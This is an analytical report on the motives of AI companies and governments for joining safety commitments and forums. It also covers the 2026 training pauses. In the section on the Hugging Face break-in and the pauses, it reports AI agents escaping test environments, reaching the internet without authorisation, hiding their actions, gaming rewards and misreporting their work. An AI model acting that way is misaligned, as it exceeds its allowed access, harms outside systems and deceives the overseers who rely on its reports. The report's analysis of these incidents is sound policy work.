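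Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set. Singer compared the two and found similar, sometimes identical, wording on testing models through simulated attacks, disclosing their capabilities and limits, and setting up safety teams. He concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

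The drafters were clearly imitating, but the companies may have had other reasons to sign. If they had mainly worried about looking worse than Western rivals, they could have signed at Seoul. Most signed only when their domestic competitors did and the invitation came from a think tank under China's industry ministry. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. A pledge that the same alliance helped produce in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company could therefore expect this pledge to become law too, and might sign to please officials or influence the later rules.

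The Chinese text adds detail on protecting data and infrastructure and on open models, but it also does not centre on red lines, the dangerous capabilities at which a company promises to act. Those promises are the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that the government did not want to appear to restrict a technology it was counting on for growth. A company trying to catch up would also have reason to avoid a promise that might make it stop.

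Large companies can also decline to follow their peers. Microsoft stayed out of the White House Accord, but by early December it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on human-centred AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland.

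### Finding out what rivals know

A developer can try a rival's public models, but it cannot examine unreleased ones or see which attacks the rival has suffered. A forum lets companies trade this information, though each gives up some secrecy.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information: flaws, such as ways round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. A company that warns others about a new dangerous capability also tells them something about how far its research has advanced, so the warning can both improve safety and satisfy their curiosity about a competitor.

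This agreement came 20 months after the Forum began, so the founders probably did not create the Forum only to get access to rivals' information. Caution about the law may also explain the delay. Researchers had worried that antitrust rules, which restrict cooperation between competitors, would limit joint work on safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease those worries.

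By 2026 members were using the Forum to work with their rivals against the copying of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through it to detect when Chinese competitors trained models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. A person familiar with the findings told the reporters that American officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in annual profit.

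The companies also have a safety argument, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they fear that cheap imitations will take their customers, and they would not have that fear without their Chinese rivals. This is the clearest case of competitive anxiety among the Forum's known activities. It is weak evidence of why the three companies founded the Forum, because it comes nearly three years later and they are cooperating out of a shared fear of outside rivals.

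Membership is also cheap. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which is an average of at most $500,000 from each of its six member companies. Even a weak motive would justify that expense for companies of this size.

### What the White House signatories did afterwards

If late joiners signed mainly for competitive position, they should have done less than earlier signatories to keep their promises. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signatories using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently judged every company on every item, agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and settled the rest by discussion with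 their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which the study gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir is given zero in one and full marks in the other. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on testing models through simulated attacks. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, mostly because companies without image or sound models received the points automatically.

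The results also show how little joining a forum can involve. All 16 companies earned the point for joining one because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Comparing the Forum's members with the other signatories supports a similar explanation.

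| Signatories | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Forum members by the end of 2024 | 6 | 74% |
| July 2023, outside the Forum (Inflection) | 1 | 37% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |

Inflection signed on the first day and still scored below the September average. One company is weak evidence, especially since Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. But the first group's high average comes entirely from the six companies in the Forum. They built some of the most capable models and had the most to test and report, so their scores may reflect their business rather than when they signed.

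Small size does not explain the low scores of the companies that joined later. Apple is one of the world's largest companies, and Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce are also large. Apple, though, had only about five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence.

Lack of disclosure explains part of the gap. A company received no credit for work that it kept private, and it may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because the rewards only work if outsiders know about them. All seven of the first signatories received at least half marks on that commitment, while eight of the nine later ones received nothing. Unclear documents explain some of this difference too. Salesforce received no credit for its reward programme because it did not specify that the programme covered AI systems.

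The later joiners therefore published less evidence of keeping their promises, and they probably also did less on flaw reporting. This doesn't establish that they signed to protect their competitive position. A company that wanted only its name on the list could receive the same score as a sincere company with few models to test. Scores from before each signing would help to tell them apart, since a company that joined for position should have changed little, but the study has none. Its authors recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after a commitment, what they have done to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway.

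### What companies refused to sign

A company's refusal to sign shows which promises it considers too burdensome, even when its rivals accept them. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI had already said it would sign. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, saying that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far.

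Neither Meta nor xAI gave its rivals' conduct as the reason for its decision. The text was already final, so signing would not have let them change it, and refusing would not have freed them from the AI Act. Meta resisted the pressure to copy its peers. xAI accepted duties concerning severe risks but rejected limits on the material it could use for training, which suggests that it judged the chapters separately.

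Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord, and it joined the Forum, none of which carries a legal penalty. But it refused to sign the code, which is tied to a law. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang also reportedly opposed the standards body with federal oversight, although Nvidia signed the Accord. Companies that mainly wanted to restrain their rivals would prefer enforceable rules. Meta and Nvidia seem to value taking part but want to remain free to change course.

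OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and, according to The Information's sources, sought federal oversight of a standards body. Companies that wanted a common rule would do this, but so might companies that already met most of the requirements and expected compliance to cost their rivals more.

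## Other reasons companies engage with safety

A company with no fear of its rivals could still have reasons to test its models or hold back a release. It might believe that the technology could kill many people, or want to avoid a lawsuit. It might depend on its industry's reputation, or on customers and staff who care about safety. Some critics think that established companies want safety rules because they hinder competitors. Any of these motives could lead a company to sign a commitment, but they differ more in how much they would lead it to give up when its rivals have promised nothing in return. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work in 2026 without such a promise from rivals, so their pauses are the best available test of these motives.

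### Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe

A developer that expects its own model to cause mass harm benefits from safeguards even if no customer or official ever hears of them. Many specialists see a serious chance of harm on that scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Assuming no further safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The figure was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or deception, and 16.6% for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

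The study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much lower. It surveyed what experts believe, not what motivates companies. Executives who share those beliefs can still release a model because they think someone else will.

Anthropic's conduct in the spring of 2026 is better evidence, because it came before any public accident. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and earns rewards for success. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of this training in February after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its practice environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about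 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped building most new features, although no rival had promised to do any of this.

Anthropic published this account itself in August, while answering for later incidents. The work also had commercial value. Customers don't want a coding model that cheats on its tasks, and better security protects a valuable model from theft. Belief in danger may have been enough to cause the freeze, but a purely commercial company could have had reasons for much of it.

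### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

An accident can change what executives believe about their models and what courts, customers and politicians demand of their companies. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that act on their own through software tools, could carry out cyberattacks. According to Business Standard, the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full ability. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, which host open AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing.

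On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet after telling the models they had no connection. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

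Both companies then held back some of their work. The table draws on their own accounts, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026), and on later press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the July break-in | OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored them in stages under tighter controls |
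| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | It restarted the run but held back some smaller experiments |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | It released the model on 3 September |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | The evaluations and most of the RL had resumed by 31 August |
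| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after one gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI attributed the August measures to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The accident also led OpenAI to build a simulation from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

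A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the break-in had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, but he later wrote that the situation was "totally different" because current models provide far more evidence of how they fail.

However, earlier evidence of danger had not prompted a strong reaction. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained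 that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both companies therefore reacted strongly only after an outsider had suffered harm and the public knew about it. They may have done so because the harm convinced them of the danger, or because it exposed them to blame.

### Whether lone restraint refutes the competitive account

Competitive anxiety does not seem to govern everything these companies do. If it did, neither would slow down without an assurance from the other, and Martin describes their position in nearly those terms, as a prisoner's dilemma. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, four days after Anthropic, its main rival, published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Six weeks after announcing the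 pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5.

How much this counts against competitive anxiety depends on how much money and time the restraint took. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That is less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate, but it excludes the cost of the delays.

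The delays were short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model down, and GPT-6.2 arrived less than seven weeks after the earliest date GPT-6.1 could have appeared. Since the lead among frontier models changes so often, a company could lose first place for a while through delays of this length, but it would not fall far behind. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also points out that the August pause was only partial, because much of the company's training and research continued.

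A comfortable lead might explain why OpenAI was willing to wait. Its public models were only slightly ahead of Anthropic's, but it was holding Astra in reserve. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it came from the company's largest training run. OpenAI may have expected Astra to put it ahead whenever it was released, though it couldn't be sure because it didn't know what Anthropic and Google had in reserve. When it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI had been selling Astra for only 25 days, so it gave up an upgrade but still had a new flagship on the market.

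Legal exposure is another reason companies engage with safety. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week in which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any that suffered damage might sue. A company in this position has reason to prevent another break-in whatever its rivals do.

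The law does not fully explain the companies' decisions to pause. No American statute required either company to do so, and the federal review of new models was voluntary. Florida's suit, filed before the break-in, did not lead to a pause. OpenAI also gave a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 that could help people suing it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A company worried only about lawsuits could have shelved the model and said less about why.

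Jain's explanation is also consistent with concern for customers. People who delegate work to an agent need it to follow instructions and report honestly, so a model that does neither is both a worse product and more dangerous. This motive explains the Astra launch less well. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Most customers would have preferred fewer interruptions, at least in the short term.

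Employees also put pressure on companies to engage with safety, because a frontier developer depends on a few people with rare skills. Around the time of the pause, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior staff who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He was speaking from outside the company, and Axios did not report why the four left. Still, the July petition had shown that many AI employees wanted a slowdown, so executives had reason to worry about losing more staff. Part of that worry is competitive, since a researcher who resigns may join a rival.

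Investors mostly discouraged engagement with safety. Both companies were preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell in the week when their leaders called for a slower pace. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. If he meant it, the delay was a larger sacrifice than two weeks of training, although it also spared the company from selling shares at a bad time.

The pauses therefore rule out the strongest version of the competitive account, in which no developer slows down unless its rivals do. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which an accident or a lawsuit can make a company pause but fear of rivals limits how long the pause lasts. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its post, writing that each company can put safety before speed on its own, but that preventing a race to the bottom required coordination between companies and government. Axios' *OpenAI slows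 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already dropped an earlier promise to pause alone if its models outgrew its safeguards.

### Shared reputation in the chemical and nuclear industries

The public may blame a whole industry for one company's accident, especially if outsiders can't tell the careful companies from the careless ones. Each company then has a reason to want the others to be safe, but also a reason to join a programme that makes the industry look safe and leave the expense to other members. By August 2026 every major American AI developer had reported some kind of cyber incident, so the industry had a shared reputation to repair. Two older industries faced this problem after far worse accidents or near-disasters.

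In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Later that decade the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to accept. In its first years the programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short and did not require independent inspection.

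*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the industry association with other chemical companies. It found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members after allowing for differences such as size and type of business. The study covers pollution rather than accidents, and because companies chose whether to join, it cannot show that membership caused the slower progress. It does show that a company can join to protect a shared reputation without improving its own conduct.

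In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of others in the industry, but that this effect shrank after the Responsible Care programme began. If the programme itself reassured investors, members had less reason to spend money on meeting its codes.

The American nuclear industry added sanctions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the institute, that the operators expected another serious accident at any plant to threaten all of them. Every operator joined, and the institute's inspectors visited and graded each plant. The chief executives learned one another's grades at private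 meetings.

Embarrassment in front of peers did not always work. The institute's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators closed it in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's board condemning its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees argues that the institute's influence depended partly on the federal regulator behind it, because an operator that ignored its peers could expect the government to step in. Plants became more reliable in the 1980s, but federal rules also tightened after the accident, so the institute's contribution is hard to measure.

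Unlike AI companies, most of the nuclear operators sold electricity as regulated monopolies in their own territories, so they could share lessons without losing customers to one another. Competition can undermine a shared interest in safety. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Boeing's efforts to catch up with Airbus led it to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result.

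AI companies' voluntary commitments resemble the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program more than the nuclear institute, because they carry no legal penalties and set up no common inspections. The chief executives therefore cannot compare results as the nuclear operators did, and a weak performer faces less embarrassment. A company that mainly wanted to protect the industry's reputation would have good reason to sign such commitments.

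### The charge that safety talk protects incumbents

Rules often cost small companies more than large ones in proportion to their income, because the cost of lawyers, testing and paperwork doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size. Established companies can therefore gain an advantage over smaller competitors from regulation that burdens them too. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of using its warnings as a strategy to capture regulators.

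Amodei replied that month by pointing to a Californian law on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported, which exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic didn't want to hold back its closest rivals, since any company catching up would pass $500 million in revenue long before it matched Anthropic's.

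Some proposals would help the leading companies. Amodei's plan for slowing the frontier includes strict limits on AI chip exports, which would hold back Chinese developers more than American ones. The planned standards body would let its three founders write the criteria. There are security reasons for the export limits and practical reasons for letting the founders write the criteria, but a company that cared only about market share would favor both.

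The critics have interests of their own. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Sacks belonged to an administration that opposed most limits on AI. They may still be right, but their accusations need evidence about what companies do. The unilateral pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the accusations, because a company that holds back its own model makes it easier for competitors to gain ground. But the pauses don't rule out that companies use safety to shape common rules, and a company that pauses sincerely may still want rules that favour it.

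### The motives and the two counterfactual tests

The no-rivals and no-danger tests cannot distinguish incumbent protection from competitive anxiety, because both motives require a rival and neither requires a real danger. The company's position can distinguish them, since only a leading company has incumbency to protect, while any company can feel competitive anxiety.

| Motive | Would it engage if its rivals vanished but the danger remained? | Would it engage if AI were harmless but its rivals remained? | Evidence from 2026 |
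|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive anxiety | No | Yes | The lone pauses were short, and Anthropic wanted coordination for any wider slowdown |
| Belief in catastrophe | Yes | No | Anthropic overhauled its training before any public accident, though this also had commercial value |
| Accidents | Yes | No | Both companies paused after July, but OpenAI had missed earlier warnings |
| Law and liability | Yes, if the law still applied | Yes, if the law still applied | OpenAI faced a lawsuit and a Senate hearing, but no statute required a pause |
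| Shared reputation | It would protect its own name but need no joint programme | Only if the public still feared AI | Every major American developer had reported an incident |
| Customers | Less, because buyers could not switch | Only if buyers still worried about safety | GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, but Astra's safeguards inconvenienced users |
| Employees | Yes, if staff would otherwise leave the field | Only if staff still believed AI was dangerous | Senior safety staff left OpenAI, for reasons that are mostly not public |
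| Protection of incumbents | No | Yes | Lone pauses helped rivals, while some proposed common rules would help the leaders |

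## Why governments join safety forums

Governments, like companies, can fear losing their technological lead or their influence over the rules. A government with no frontier developer at home may be unable to examine the models its citizens use or find experts who understand them. Leaders also care about their standing, and hosting a summit makes them look important at home and abroad.

A state with all of these fears will tend to attend safety forums and then resist any limits that would slow its own companies. It resists because it fears losing its lead, and its other fears are reasons to attend.

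### How a policy passes from one state to another

No government had an AI safety institute before November 2023, but by early 2025 about ten had one or something similar. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews research on why governments adopt the same policy at around the same time. It discusses four mechanisms, each of which should leave different evidence. One is social construction, also called emulation.

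| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the policy | What an observer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state or a lender makes refusal costly | A threat, or a condition attached to aid or trade |
| Competition | A rival would gain by being the only one with the policy | A quick response to the rival's move |
| Learning | Other countries' experience changes its view of what works | New evidence first, then spending on the parts that do the work |
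| Emulation | Respected countries have the policy, so it looks like something a modern state should have | The same name and form, with less attention to function |

Of the four, competition is closest to the fear of falling behind, but much of the research on it concerns governments that cut taxes or loosened rules to attract investors. Fear of rivals can therefore lead governments to set up safety institutes, to deregulate, or sometimes to do both.

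Most coercion over AI rules has been against them. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. No government seems to have founded a safety institute under threat.

### Britain's bid to lead

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. It presented the taskforce largely as a way to build Britain's own capabilities and keep the country competitive. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed risks including threats to human existence. In June he told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

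The emphasis moved to safety after the people building the technology had described its dangers to Sunak, which is consistent with his having learned from them. But he also spoke about where the rules would be based. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and Britain had no vote on it because it had left the Union. Britain also had no leading developer under British ownership, as Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. A summit offered influence that Britain could not get from its market or its companies.

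In a speech in October 2023, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He did not offer a strict British law to go with the summit. A government worried about losing developers to other countries would prefer an institute to a law, because an institute places little burden on developers. But a government that thought it too early to know what to regulate would have made the same choice.

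In its founding paper for the institute, the government stated that the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This reflects a fear of not knowing, which would remain even if every developer were friendly. The institute also outlasted the time in office of the politician who created it. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and was still paying it to test American models in 2026. Hosting a summit brings prestige for a week or so, so a desire for prestige explains the summit better than it explains the institute.

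On the first day of the Bletchley summit, within a week of Sunak's announcement, the United States announced in London that it would set up its own institute. The timing looks like an attempt to share the attention, but the two governments may have had similar plans and chosen the same week to reveal them. The Biden administration had issued a long executive order on AI two days before the summit, and it must have spent months preparing it.

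### China's seat and China's institute

Some British politicians objected to inviting China to Bletchley. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the declaration. The hosts reserved part of the second day for governments they considered like-minded and did not include China.

Two weeks earlier, in October 2023, President Xi Jinping had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, the Chinese government claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposed "exclusive groups" that would hold others back. From Beijing's point of view, the network of safety institutes agreed at Seoul was rather like such a group. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore,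 South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the launch and in an English-language article, the association described itself as China's version of an AI safety institute.

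Unlike the British and American institutes, the Chinese body mainly represented China abroad and advised the government as of mid-2025, and Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself. It is a coalition of existing universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, and its listed address is at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly said they had the government's support, though the exact relationship was unclear.

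Emulation predicts that a government would copy the name without the testing. Fear of exclusion could also explain this choice, since the association let China send a representative to meetings of institutes and placed no new duty on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

The experts seem to have had another motive. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, long before there was a network to be left out of. Bletchley helped them by making the subject respectable in China. Singer and colleagues treat the association as a victory for these scientists and as an example of how an idea can spread between political systems without a treaty. The scientists had therefore learned about the subject, while the state that backed them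 mostly wanted to be included. The missing tests are also weaker evidence than they look, because some member organisations already evaluated models, including for whether they could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 was an early sign of how seriously China's leaders took the subject. Premier Li Qiang warned there that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He also spoke about risks, but his main proposal was another forum, a world AI cooperation organisation that China would host, probably in Shanghai.

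### From safety in Britain to investment in Paris

The summits changed their subject as they moved, from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi.

Three weeks before the Paris summit in February 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a free model whose capabilities shook financial markets. As the summit period began, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and compared it with Stargate, the American data-centre project that Trump had presented in January. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, and in the same week dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said she wanted Europe to be more competitive and denied that American pressure had caused the change. If she was right, this fits the older pattern in which competition between states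 leads them to loosen rules.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then declined to sign the statement, which China signed.

Fear of China could explain the American refusal, though the United States already feared Chinese competition when it signed at Bletchley in 2023. Between the two summits, a new president took office and DeepSeek made China look much closer to the United States in AI. These events happened within a few weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the refusal. The Trump administration also disliked regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

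Britain also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Some observers thought Britain was staying close to Washington, which the government denied. Britain signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit, so it was not avoiding all commitments. About 60 others had already signed the statement, so a fear of exclusion should have pushed Britain to sign too. Either its objections to the text were sincere or it cared more about its standing in Washington than in Paris.

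### India and the states without frontier developers

Most governments have almost no chance of leading in AI, but they can lose access. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance, including Bletchley. Seven countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, took part in none.

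Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, where he focused on access to AI. He argued that governance also meant ensuring that everyone could use AI, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. In 2024, his government had approved a programme of about $1.25 billion, much of it to give Indian researchers and companies cheap use of AI chips. When India hosted the next summit, the declaration focused on widening access.

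Many of these states would have come even if AI were harmless. They were afraid of becoming permanent customers of a few American and Chinese companies, under rules they had not helped to write. This is competitive anxiety in a broad sense, although they feared dependence rather than being overtaken. It also leads to different requests, since a state that wants more AI has little reason to ask for slower frontier development unless it thinks the leaders' models threaten it too. Some of these states also wanted a part in testing, including Kenya, the only African member of the network of institutes.

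The United States signed in Delhi after refusing in Paris, under the same president. It still opposed international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. But the Delhi declaration imposed no limit on American developers, and in July 2025 Trump had ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages. If the United States had not signed, it would have left China to offer access to AI to more than 80 governments, most of them possible customers.

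### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Summits with dozens of members cannot settle much between the United States and China, which build nearly all the most capable models. Their officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint result. Two years later, during Trump's state visit to Beijing, the two governments returned to the idea of talks. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, both worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

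After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the White House announced a channel for the two sides to contact each other about AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua lists the same two items in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in the talks before the summit. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

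The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call the technology. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that both countries would use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence".

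Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These hazards threaten both countries, so each has a reason to want warnings from the other, regardless of which is ahead.

But a warning also reveals something about the sender's progress, as it does between members of the Frontier Model Forum. The country that knows less about its rival gains more from exchanging warnings, and either country may withhold reports of the incidents that would reveal the most. No published part of the agreement announced in September addresses this problem.

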